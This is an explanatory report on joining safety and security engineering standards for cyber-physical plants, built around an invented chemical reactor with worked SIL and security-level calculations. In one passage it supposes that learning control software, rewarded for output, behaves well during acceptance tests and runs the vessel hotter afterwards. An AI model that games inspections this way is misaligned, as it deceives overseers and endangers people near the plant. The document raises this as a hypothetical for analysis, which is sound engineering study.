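# Combining safety and security engineering standards for cyber-physical systems

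## Hazards, threats and why they were analysed separately

Safety engineering analyses how technical systems cause harm by accident and tries to make such accidents rare. Security engineering analyses how people attack systems and tries to stop them. For most of their history the two fields had little to do with each other. They overlap in cyber-physical systems, such as chemical plants, trains and cars, where computers control physical equipment. Anyone who gains control of the computers also gains control of the equipment.

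International standards still follow the older division. For industrial plants, IEC 61508 grades protective equipment by how dependable it must be, and IEC 62443 grades protection by the strength of attacker it should withstand. Road vehicles have a similar pair, ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. Efforts to join the pairs are fairly recent. According to *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), an International Electrotechnical Commission technical report on using the two plant standards together, the parts of IEC 61508 published in 2010 took into account that security can affect safety. According to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), engineers used to assume that malicious software could not affect a safety system, either because its hardware and software were custom-made or because an "air gap" separated it from outside networks. In practice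 the gap is often a myth, and manufacturers now build safety systems from ordinary commercial hardware, software and network equipment.

### A reactor and its protections

An invented plant illustrates the terms. Two liquids react in a closed steel vessel and give off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel, and a control computer reads a temperature sensor and adjusts the cooling-water valve to keep the contents near 80 °C. If the cooling is insufficient, the reaction speeds up, gives off heat faster, and can run away until the pressure bursts the vessel.

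Three further protections back up the control computer. At 95 °C an alarm sounds, and the operator has a few minutes to cut the feed by hand. At 110 °C a separate emergency trip, with its own sensor and small computer, automatically shuts the feed valve. Engineers call this kind of trip a safety instrumented system. The last protection is a mechanical relief valve, which contains no software. A spring holds it shut until the pressure forces it open and the contents vent into a catch tank. The control computer is connected to the company's office network because managers want production figures, and the maintenance engineer plugs the same laptop into both the control computer and the trip.

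A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad enough conditions. This definition follows Nancy Leveson of MIT, who contributed a chapter to Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). In the reactor, the hazard is overheated contents. A heatwave that warms the cooling water is not a hazard in this sense, since no designer can prevent heatwaves. Leveson gives the example of an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, where the hazard is the aircraft's closeness to the mountain, not the mountain itself. The process industry's own safety standard, IEC 61511, has a looser definition, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* translates as a potential source of damage. Under that definition, the reacting liquids would be the hazard. Leveson's definition suits a combined analysis better, because a plant can reach a hazardous state by accident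 or through someone's deliberate action.

A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is a potential deliberate action that would cause loss by exploiting it. A factory password left on the control computer is a vulnerability, and the threat is that someone uses it to log in and close the cooling valve. Leveson treats hazard and vulnerability as basically equivalent, but they seem distinct in the reactor, where the password is a weakness even when the vessel is cold and empty. Guidance on machinery from IEC (2019), since replaced by a newer edition, describes separate steps in which threats exploit vulnerabilities and the resulting attacks can impair the safety functions.

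Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (paraphrased from *functional safety*, 2013, an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary). The emergency trip is an example. A thicker vessel wall also makes the plant safer, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

Sources define safety and security differently. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti et al., 2021) defines safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks. ISO/IEC Guide 51, as cited in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao's 2026 paper on Chinese terminology, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, whatever the cause. A reactor that never fails by accident but that any passer-by could blow up from a laptop is safe but insecure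 under the first definition, and unsafe under Guide 51. The Guide 51 definition seems to describe such a plant better, so this report uses it from here on. Security means protection against deliberate action, and therefore overlaps with safety. Leveson goes further and treats security as part of safety, arguing that intent matters little for preventing losses.

### Four ways for the reactor to overheat

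Plant engineers usually use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to search for causes. Specialists in the design, operation and maintenance of the process list its possible deviations, such as "temperature too high", and record feasible causes and likely consequences for each. Control Global's *Safety and security*, which shows part of such a study for a simple chemical reactor, recommends listing the control system as a cause wherever its failure, or unauthorised access to it, could start the deviation. Failure and intrusion are then listed in the same column, although they respond quite differently to the engineers' defences. It helps to distinguish four sources of harm and ask whether each one adapts to defences.

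Random hardware failure is the most familiar cause of hazards. A cooling pump's bearing seizes, or a temperature sensor drifts and reads low. The International Labour Organization's *Encyclopaedia* attributes such failures to physical faults, for instance from wear and tear, that occur randomly in time. An ISO definition, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces under *Random Failure*, also includes human errors from inattention, stress or tiredness. That would cover a tired operator who misses an alarm. Nobody can predict when the next bearing will seize, but a company with hundreds of similar pumps can count how often bearings seize. Random failures do not adapt to safeguards, so adding a second pump does not make the first wear out in a new way. Unless the two pumps share a weakness, losing both at once is far less likely than losing one.

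Systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design or software. Typical triggers in the ILO Encyclopaedia are a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, bad sensor data, wrong operator entries and a poorly designed interface. Suppose the programmer of the trip assumed that the two feed valves would never be open together, so the trip calculates the wrong limit whenever they are. By the ISO definition in the IADC Lexicon, a failure like this occurs with probability 1 once its conditions hold. Wear tests on a thousand trips would not reveal the error, and a second, identical trip would fail at the same moment as the first. The error does not adapt either, but it stays in place until somebody corrects it. A person who learns which valves to open can therefore cause the failure at will, so the security engineer regards the error as a vulnerability, while the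 safety engineer regards it as a systematic fault.

In a deliberate attack from outside, the cause does adapt. An intruder enters through the office network, closes the cooling valve and feeds normal temperatures to the operator's screen. If the company cuts the office connection, the intruder may try the maintenance laptop, which also reaches the trip. Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers, in another chapter of the collection by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, observe that unintended events recur and so yield statistics, while past data is less useful against opponents who keep inventing new tactics. They suggest using game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices) where frequencies cannot establish the level of risk. Protective layers also lose some of their value under attack. Bloomfield and colleagues expect security considerations to challenge the independence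 of safety barriers. In this example, wear does not link the control computer to the trip, but an attacker can do so through the laptop they share.

The last source is a component of the plant that acts strategically, choosing its behaviour according to how others, including its assessors, will respond. The ordinary example is a dishonest employee, such as an operator who finds the alarm a nuisance, disconnects it on night shifts and reconnects it before each inspection. If the control computer were replaced with software that learns and plans, and whose training rewarded output, that software could hold the temperature well inside the limits during acceptance tests and run the vessel much hotter afterwards. Such a component adapts, and it may already know where the alarm limits lie, when the tests take place and what the inspectors measure, which an outside attacker would have to find out.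 Some of the evidence about the plant also passes through the component under suspicion. Bloomfield and colleagues touch on a related worry when they ask engineers to consider that a software tool might deliberately leave findings unreported, though their subject there is malicious interference with the evidence, not a component with aims of its own.

### Different professions, vocabularies and evidence

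Safety engineers developed their methods for causes that do not adapt. Fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures), HAZOP and similar methods date from the 1970s and earlier. Leveson recounts that systems of that period were simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively and remove most design errors before use. The remaining problems were mainly physical failures, so component reliability became a convenient stand-in for safety.

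Security had other origins. Bieder and Pettersen Gould write that until the end of the Cold War the word referred mostly to protecting the state against foreign states, and civilian industries dealt with it to the extent that they contributed to military defence. Even in the 1990s, regulators and managers gave much less attention to security threats than to accidents, and this changed only with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Computer security had a separate origin. The classic paper that Zhao cites for it discusses how to prevent the unauthorised use or modification of information, which can happen without any physical harm.

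Safety and security practitioners also differ. David Brooks and Michael Coole, also in the 2020 collection, compare what each profession expects its members to know. An earlier study by Brooks of 104 university security courses in four countries identified thirteen categories of knowledge, with safety only a supporting one. Both professions use the same general risk management standard, ISO 31000, but safety practitioners apply it to hazards and security practitioners to malicious people. Brooks and Coole conclude that the professions will drift further apart as each seeks recognition. Because they compare workplace safety officers with corporate security managers, their findings are only indirect evidence about the engineers who design trips and firewalls. The French nuclear institute IRSN provides a small example for those engineers. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear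 security* (Jalouneix, Cousinou and colleagues, 2009) describes two complementary approaches with the same ultimate purpose and separate methods. The working group consisted of two members from the institute's nuclear defence division and two from its safety divisions.

Inconsistent vocabulary is a practical obstacle. About five of the thirty pages in the IEC report on joining the plant standards cover common terms that have different definitions, and the report notes that even "safety" and "security" have different meanings in existing documents. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) treats this ambiguity as a serious problem in critical infrastructure protection, where many disciplines have to work together, and proposes a framework just to clarify the two words.

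"Risk" is a good example of a shared word with two contents. In safety, as *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) sets out, the traditional calculation is

risk = likelihood of the hazard × severity of the hazard,

while the security version is

risk = (threat × access) × (business impact, loss of confidentiality and so on).

For the reactor, the safety engineer can estimate likelihood from pump records. The security engineer has to judge who might want to attack the plant and what they could reach, and the impact may include harm that injures no one, such as the theft of a recipe. The two analyses therefore rely on different evidence. Zhao lists failure rates and hazard coverage for safety, and blocked attack paths and the handling of known vulnerabilities for security. Safety researchers also want accident data to be as open as possible,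 as Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out, while security research may require confidentiality.

Of these three differences, the difference in evidence looks like the hardest to overcome. A company can put the two professions in one office and give them one glossary, but it still has no record of past intrusions that would serve the same purpose as the pump records. Bloomfield and colleagues identify the same difficulty. They say that adding security to a safety analysis leaves the hazards unchanged, but judgements about how likely those hazards are to end in an accident may have to change.

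### Which way the harm runs

One popular way to distinguish the fields, in Bloomfield and colleagues' version, is that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. "Environment" here means everything around the system, including people. The more common distinction is by intent, with safety dealing with accidents and security with deliberate acts. Four events at the reactor show where the two distinctions differ.

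| | Plant harms its surroundings | Surroundings harm the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The pump seizes and the vessel bursts | A river floods the control room |
| Deliberate act | An intruder stops the cooling and the vessel bursts | An intruder locks the control computer and demands a ransom |

The formula and the distinction by intent classify the seized pump and the ransom the same way, but they classify the flood and the intruder who bursts the vessel differently. Under the formula, the flood would be a security matter, although security specialists have no particular expertise in flooding. The intruder's attack makes combined analysis necessary. Bakirtzis, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Challenges of Cyber-Physical Systems Security Modeling*, warn that adversaries can deliberately trigger accidents in cyber-physical systems. The harm passes from the surroundings into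 the plant and back out, so each half of the formula describes only half of the event.

Insiders also complicate the formula, since a breach can begin within the system. A strategic component is the extreme case. Under the formula, it is a problem for safety engineers because it is part of the plant and the harm runs outward, but it responds to the defence as security engineers expect an opponent to. Zhao finds the formula useful for showing direction but says it is not a complete definition.

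Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Chinese has *anquan* (安全), which Zhao wants engineers to reserve for safety, using *anbao* (安保) for security. He worries that a shared word could mislead reviewers. Suppose the safety argument for a self-driving car states that every identified hazard has a countermeasure, and an attacker finds a way to install false software updates. If the paperwork calls this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask how the car checks its updates. The example is plausible, but Zhao offers no data on actual reviews, and the IEC's pages of conflicting definitions suggest that having two words, as English does, does little to prevent confusion.

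### Co-analysis and co-engineering

Proposals for combining the two fields differ in how much they combine. Co-analysis means one risk analysis that covers both accidental failures and attacks. Kolb and colleagues place it in the risk-assessment phase, where engineers identify, analyse and evaluate what could go wrong, and they survey fourteen modelling methods for it. For the reactor, a co-analysis would produce a single diagram or table that shows a stuck actuator, a programming error and an intruder as possible causes of a closed cooling valve. They caution that the methods mostly merge existing safety and security models and add nothing specific to capture how the two interact, so a shared diagram does not by itself show that a measure against intruders has made the alarm slower.

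Co-engineering is broader and means coordinating safety and security work over the whole life of the system. The IEC report uses the term for its recommendations on activities at each life-cycle stage, and it also covers preparing for and handling incidents. At the reactor, this would include deciding, years after start-up, whether to install an urgent security update on the trip before the safety engineers have time to retest it. Co-engineering does not require a single analysis. In a framework by Johnson and Kelly that Zhao describes, the safety and security teams work largely independently and exchange information through agreed synchronisation. A project could also do a joint analysis at the design stage and then leave the work to separate departments, but its list of threats would go out of date as attackers found new routes into the plant.

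## What IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 each measure

IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 both grade protection from one to four, but they apply the grades to different things. A safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508 applies to one safety function, such as "shut the feed valve when the contents reach 110 °C", while a security level (SL) in IEC 62443 applies to a whole section of the plant's control system. The shared numbering makes the two scales easy to confuse, and engineers confuse levels even within safety. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, describes equating the assurance levels of aircraft electronics with the integrity levels of cars as a common mistake.

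### From hazard analysis to a required SIL

IEC 61508 organises safety work as a life cycle that runs from the first concept of a plant to its dismantling. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, presents it as sixteen phases. In the first five, engineers describe the concept, fix the scope, analyse hazards and risks, write the overall safety requirements, and allocate those requirements to particular protections. They determine the required SIL during allocation, before anyone builds the trip. The remaining phases cover planning, construction, installation, validation, operation, modification and decommissioning.

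There are several ways to determine the required SIL. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, mentions risk graphs and tables, which many sectors use, and minimum SILs, which the Norwegian petroleum industry sets in advance. Process plants mainly use layers of protection analysis, which multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protection fails to stop it.

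Take some invented figures for the reactor. The plant loses cooling once every five years, the operator fails to cut the feed in time on one occasion in ten, and the relief valve fails on one occasion in a hundred. Without the trip, the vessel would burst about

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year,

or once in 5,000 years. If the company will tolerate one burst in a million years, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in 200 demands. The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently, and an intruder who can reach several of them would break that assumption.

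A failure probability of 1 in 200, or 0.005, falls in SIL 2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop guide from a cross-industry group, gives the following bands for low-demand functions, which rarely have to act.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
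| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

According to Lundteigen and Rausand, SIL 3 is the highest level that process plants use for low-demand functions, while critical functions in railway signalling often need SIL 4. IEC 61508 uses a different measure, dangerous failures per hour, for functions that operate frequently or continuously. For these functions, SIL 2 means a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

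### Calculating the failure probability of the trip

The worst failures of a trip are dangerous and undetected. The sensor sticks at a normal reading, or the feed valve seizes open, and nobody knows until the next test or the next emergency. Suppose the trip's sensor, computer and valve together have a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about one failure in 57 years, and a technician tests the whole chain once a year (T = 8,760 hours). Straight after a test the trip works. After t hours, the probability that it has failed is roughly λt. This grows steadily to λT by the next test, so the average over the year is half the final value:

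λT/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.0088.

That is in the SIL 2 band. The risk analysis required 0.005, which is in the same band, so a trip can have the right SIL and still miss its target. Testing every six months would halve the average to 0.0044, which meets the target. The company could also install a second channel, with its own sensor, computer and valve, so that either channel could stop the feed alone.

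If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed after t hours would be (λt)². Its average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Squaring 0.0088 gives 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

Duplicates are rarely independent. The two valves may come from one faulty batch, or the same technician may reassemble both wrongly. The standard's simplified formulas represent common-cause failures with a fraction β, the share of failures that disable both channels together. With β at 10%, and leaving out repair times and the faults that the equipment detects by itself, the average is

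[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The trip is now in the SIL 3 band, with a failure probability about one-ninth that of a single channel. Common cause accounts for about 91% of that probability, so making the channels more independent would help far more than improving either one.

The result is also very close to the edge of the band. At a β of 11% the average would be about 1.04 × 10⁻³, and the trip would be back in SIL 2. Probably no one could distinguish 10% from 11% at a particular plant. The 61508 Association observes that engineers typically adopt the most conservative value of β without a proper evaluation. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes in the forthcoming third edition of Part 2, which covers hardware and systems.

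The 61508 Association works through a larger example, a pressure trip with three sensors, duplicated or triplicated electronics and two valves. Its average failure probability is 1.29 × 10⁻³. The valves contribute 81% of this, mostly through common-cause failures, and the electronics less than 0.2%. The electronics' small share probably matters for combining safety with security, because they are the part that a remote intruder would attack.

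Imperfect tests make the figures worse. For the valves in this example, the Association assumes that the yearly test finds 85% of dangerous failures, because the procedure does not check for internal leakage. After similar allowances for the other parts, and a higher share of common-cause failures among the three sensors, the risk reduction factor drops from 777 to 295. If the yearly test of the single-channel reactor trip found 90% of dangerous failures and the rest stayed hidden until an overhaul after ten years, its average probability of failure on demand would rise from 0.0088 to about 0.017, which meets only SIL 1.

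### What a SIL claim needs besides the number

These calculations cover random hardware failures. A SIL claim must also meet requirements on architecture, systematic faults and software, and Lundteigen and Rausand stress that meeting some of them does not make up for missing another.

The architectural requirements concern how many faults the equipment can have and still do its job. A single channel tolerates none. Two channels tolerate one fault if either can stop the feed, and three channels tolerate one if they act on a majority vote. The two-channel trip could therefore reach the SIL 3 band by calculation and still not qualify for SIL 3 if its architecture or development did not meet that level's requirements.

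For systematic faults, IEC 61508 grades each element by its systematic capability, on a scale that corresponds to the four SILs. The grade is a measure of confidence that the people who specified, designed and checked the element avoided or controlled such faults to the degree required for the corresponding SIL. It applies only if users of the element follow the manufacturer's instructions. An element achieves a systematic capability, whereas a SIL is a requirement on a safety function. Users of the standard seem to confuse the two, since IEC (2026) lists a clarification of the difference among the main changes in the third edition of Part 1. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor.

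Software has no wear-out rate to put into the formula, and a 10% allowance for hardware would not cover a programming error, such as the wrong trip limit described earlier, in two channels that run the same program. The standard therefore measures how rigorously software was developed. Engineers select development techniques from checklists according to the SIL. These techniques include semi-formal specification, modular design, restricted programming languages and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). The draft third edition of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), covers requirements, design, testing and later modification, and has mandatory annexes on choosing techniques and on how far to trust software tools.

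The link between rigour of this kind and the failure probability in the table looks more like a convention than a measured result. Lundteigen and Rausand present the rules as ensuring that causes other than random failure have a negligible effect, but following the techniques for SIL 3 does not demonstrate that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands. Still, Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, find a general consensus across industries that it makes sense to match the rigour of development to the trust that a system needs, at least for accidental faults. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, points out that standards derive SILs in different ways, and thinks none of them explains the concept satisfactorily.

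### Dividing the plant into zones and conduits

IEC 62443 starts from the plant's computers and the connections between them. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC develop it jointly, and according to ISA, the IEC has designated it a horizontal series, which all relevant IEC committees are to use. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance, defines a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk, function, location or similar criteria. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. Part 3-2 requires or recommends separating business systems from control systems, and separating out safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and anything connected through an external network.

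The reactor then has four zones: the office network, the control computer with the operator's screen, the trip, and the maintenance laptop. Three conduits connect them. One links the office network to the control computer, and the other two link the laptop to the control computer and to the trip. The relief valve is purely mechanical, so it needs no security level. Drawing the diagram makes the shared laptop hard to overlook.

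The company next chooses a security level for each zone and conduit. ISAGCA defines a security level generally as the measure of confidence that a zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The four levels are defined in terms of attackers, although this general definition resembles a measure of reliability.

| SL | Violation to protect against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
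|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

SL 1 covers an operator who opens the wrong screen and changes a setting by mistake. The attackers in SL 3 and SL 4 have the same means and skills, and differ only in their resources and motivation.

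### Assigning security levels to the reactor

Part 3-2 requires a risk assessment for choosing the levels but leaves the method to the plant's owner. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) explains a fairly simple method from a German guideline for railway signalling. Analysts score each realistic type of attacker from 2 to 4 on resources and on know-how, then use a table to convert the two scores into a preliminary level. They take the highest preliminary level and can lower it by at most one if the attacker would have to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do little harm to safety.

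Suppose the company is worried about a criminal group with moderate resources and knowledge of this make of control system. Both scores are 3, which gives a preliminary SL 3. There seems to be no reason to go lower for the trip. The group could infect the laptop from abroad, leave few traces and wait for the engineer to plug it in. A disabled trip could end in a burst vessel. The trip therefore gets SL 3, and so does the laptop, which can reprogram it. The control computer is at least as easy to reach, but an intruder there can do only limited harm to safety while the trip works, so SL 2 is defensible. This argument relies on the trip, so it fails if the laptop has only SL 2 protection. The office network can stay under the company's ordinary IT security programme.

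A single security level is a simplification of seven levels, one for each of the foundational requirements under which IEC 62443 groups its technical requirements. Gilsinn and Schierholz (2010) proposed such a list, or vector, in *Security Assurance Levels*, arguing that security is much harder to reduce to one number because it has to deal with many more kinds of consequence and circumstance than a SIL does. For the reactor, the company might set the levels as follows.

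| Foundational requirement | Example at the reactor | Control computer | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Nobody can log in with a factory password | 2 | 3 |
| Use control | The operator can silence an alarm but not change the trip limit | 2 | 3 |
| System integrity | The equipment detects an altered program | 2 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot copy the recipe | 2 | 1 |
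| Restricted data flow | Production figures can leave the zone, but office commands cannot enter | 2 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn quickly that someone has changed a limit | 2 | 3 |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not stop the equipment | 2 | 3 |

The reactor's trip stores no recipe, so its confidentiality level can be low. The IEC gives a similar example, in which a zone without confidential data has level 1 or even 0 for confidentiality and 3 for several other requirements. Braband counts 78,125 possible combinations of levels and considers four enough for railway signalling. All four set resource availability at level 1 because he thinks it has little effect on safety, presumably because a train can stop when its signals fail. The reactor's trip has to act when the temperature rises, so copying the railway default would be unwise.

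IEC 62443 also distinguishes three types of security level. The target level is the one the plant needs, according to the risk assessment. The capability level is what a product can provide when properly installed and configured. The achieved level is what the finished plant has. A manufacturer might sell a trip computer with capability level 3 for authentication, but if the installer leaves the factory password in place, the achieved level is far below the target. If the trip computer is too old to support user accounts, IEC 62443 allows compensating countermeasures, such as locking the programming port in a steel cabinet and giving the key to the shift supervisor.

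SILs have a comparable distinction, which Lundteigen and Rausand label required, claimed and achieved SIL. Rolle (2014), in *SIL upstream and downstream, EUROCAE document 039/ ED-80*, observes that in IEC 61508 people use "SIL" for both the requirement and the proof, while IEC 62443 names target, achieved and capability levels separately. The parallel is useful but limited, because operators can support an achieved SIL with operating experience and failure reports, whereas a year without a known intrusion is much weaker evidence of an achieved SL. There may have been no attempts during that year, or an attacker may have succeeded and be waiting to act.

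### Why a SIL does not convert into an SL

Braband finds no simple match between SILs and SLs, but notes that SL 1 resembles what safety engineers already do about operator error and foreseeable misuse. Of the 41 requirements for SL 1, railway safety standards directly cover more than half, and good practice in railway safety covers about another quarter. The rest mostly concern availability and traceability, which safety cases usually leave out. He concludes that any system with a SIL should also meet SL 1. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends starting at SL 2 instead, because SL 1 covers only casual or coincidental misuse.

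Above SL 1, a system's SIL and SL can change independently. Adding a second channel moves the reactor's trip from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 3 band, but if both channels accept programs from the same laptop, the trip withstands no stronger attacker than before. Replacing the factory password makes intrusion harder but does not change λ, T or β. Two identical reactors, one making paint and the other a product whose supply a hostile government wants to disrupt, could have the same required SIL and quite different target SLs. A table for converting between the two would need information about who might attack the plant, because a SIL bounds a failure probability while an SL specifies the kind of attacker to be withstood.

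A 2015 draft of Part 3-2, which Braband examines in detail, included a method for calculating an SL in the manner of a SIL. It rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them to get a risk R, and divided R by a tolerable risk of 4 to get a "cyber security risk reduction factor". The target level was this factor minus 0.25, rounded down, with a maximum of 4. For an attack on the reactor's trip with critical impact (5) and "unlikely" likelihood (2), R is 10, the factor is 2.5 and the target is SL 2. For the same vessel and possible explosion, the target rises to SL 3 if the analysts rate the likelihood "possible" (3) and falls to SL 1 if they rate it "remote" (1).

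The draft failed its vote. Braband lists several defects, including a tolerable risk of 4 that nobody justified and a single result where the rest of the standard calls for seven. He also objects to multiplying the ratings, because they are ordinal. "Possible" ranks above "unlikely", but nothing establishes that it is one and a half times as likely, so the product has no meaning. The most damaging objection for any conversion is probably that the draft contained no explanation of how a given amount of risk reduction corresponds to a given type of attacker. The version of Part 3-2 published in 2020 prescribes no such formula.

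One could avoid this problem by defining security levels differently. Blanquart and colleagues describe an aviation scheme in which the level depends on how many steps a protection lowers the likelihood of a threat. A protection that lowers the likelihood from "frequent" to "extremely remote", a reduction of three steps, gets level B, the second highest. This is much closer to the idea of a SIL. But Blanquart and colleagues acknowledge that the final effect still depends on how likely attacks are and what the attackers can do, which the designer cannot fully control or predict.

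SILs can also help to rank security problems by their consequences. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) studied a fleet of partly remote-controlled vehicles for an underground mine. They included sabotage and intentional misuse in a safety analysis under a related machinery standard, IEC 62061, and found hazards that the original analysis did not cover. They assigned SILs to these hazards to prioritize them. They sometimes had to turn to security standards for countermeasures, and they write that engineers need to translate the required rigour from one field to the other, but they give no general rule for doing so.

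The lack of a conversion is a practical problem because the safety figure is valid only if nobody has tampered with the trip. Suppose there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that an intruder had disabled the single-channel trip by the time the reactor needed it. The failure probability would rise from 0.0088 to about 0.019, and the trip would fall from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The safety engineer needs the probability of sabotage to finish the calculation, but cannot get it from the fact that the trip zone has achieved SL 3, because the level does not measure how many capable attackers are interested in this plant or how often they would succeed.

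## How the process industry joined the two standards

Standards for process plants have addressed tampering with safety equipment in stages. IEC 61508 has recommended a security analysis since 2010, but only where the hazard analysis finds a foreseeable threat. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants, has required a security assessment for safety instrumented systems since 2016. TR 63069, the IEC's 2019 report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, advises engineers to assume during the safety assessment that the security measures work, but some specialists consider this rash.

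### The conditional clauses of IEC 61508

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on the security clauses of the two standards, uses a reactor much like this one to show several ways an intruder can undermine a safety analysis. The intruder can create a hazard by letting in more of the reactants, or stop a safety function from acting by blocking its sensor or changing its program. Less obviously, the intruder can make a familiar hazard more frequent, for example by interrupting the cooling every week when the company expected to lose it once in five years. The trip may work every time, but the repeated overheating could shorten the life of the vessel. A trip that acts weekly is also no longer a low-demand function, so its average probability of failure on demand stops being the right measure.

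Part 1 of IEC 61508:2010 requires engineers to determine the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, and clause 7.4.2.3 expressly includes malevolent or unauthorised action. If they conclude that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a security threats analysis, using "should" rather than "shall", which marks a requirement in IEC standards. If they identify threats, clause 7.5.2.2 also recommends analysing vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. Notes to both clauses cite IEC 62443 for guidance.

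Only the first step is compulsory. The company has to consider that an intruder might close the cooling valve, but it can conform to the standard without finding out how the intruder would get in. It could also decide that malice is not reasonably foreseeable at a small plant, and then the later steps would not apply. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Part 3, on software, requires a component's safety manual to describe any security measures the manufacturer has implemented. If there are none, the manual can presumably leave security out.

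### The compulsory assessment in IEC 61511

Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511-1:2016 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessors must list the devices they cover, which can include the control system and anything else connected to the safety system. They must describe the threats that could exploit weaknesses in those devices, including unintended events from human error as well as attacks, and the likelihood and possible consequences of each event. They must also determine what further risk reduction the plant needs. Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design with the necessary resilience against the identified risks. These clauses are still current, because the set of documents that the IEC issued in February 2026 as "IEC 61511:2026" contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment.

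The assessment at the reactor would have to cover the maintenance laptop because it connects to the trip. Other clauses restrict what someone at that laptop can do. The functions for changing the trip's program or bypassing the trip need access protection, and staff may enable write access only through a documented process with safeguards such as authentication. The standard also restricts "forcing", which makes the trip's computer use a typed-in value instead of the sensor's reading. A technician might force the input to 80 °C for an hour while replacing the sensor. If an intruder did the same unnoticed, the trip would no longer respond to the reactor's actual temperature. Forcing a trip that is still in service therefore requires special procedures and access security, and has to be announced or set off an alarm.

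According to a note to clause 8.2.4, the plant's owner, not the supplier, usually has the information needed for the assessment, so the owner may have to carry it out. Owners may find this difficult. In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, the consultants Cusimano and Gale (2018) count 479 pages in the documents the standard refers to for guidance, and find no concise instructions in them. They recommend a "cyber PHA", modelled on the process hazard analysis that plants already carry out.

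The assessors first visit the plant and draw the network as it actually is, using only techniques that cannot disturb the safety system. They then hold a workshop with people from operations, engineering, IT and safety. The team starts from a consequence in the existing hazard study, usually one that a control failure could cause or that the safety instrumented system guards against, and looks for ways somebody could bring it about. For the reactor, the consequence might be the burst vessel, and the scenario might be that a contractor's infected laptop raises the trip limit from 110 °C to 180 °C. The team takes the severity from the safety study, judges the likelihood, notes the existing countermeasures and, if the remaining risk is too high, recommends more, such as a lock on the programming port.

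An advantage of this method is that the safety and security studies cover the same burst vessel and rate its severity on the same scale. The likelihood estimates have much weaker support. Cusimano and Gale argue that a team can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act by splitting it into threats and vulnerabilities, but they acknowledge that no database of frequencies exists for cyber events and that the workshop's likelihoods are mostly relative to one another. A team could therefore defend the judgement that an infected laptop is more likely than a break-in at the control room, but it could not use either likelihood in the calculation that set the trip's required SIL. Cusimano and Gale call the method proven but give no results from plants that have used it.

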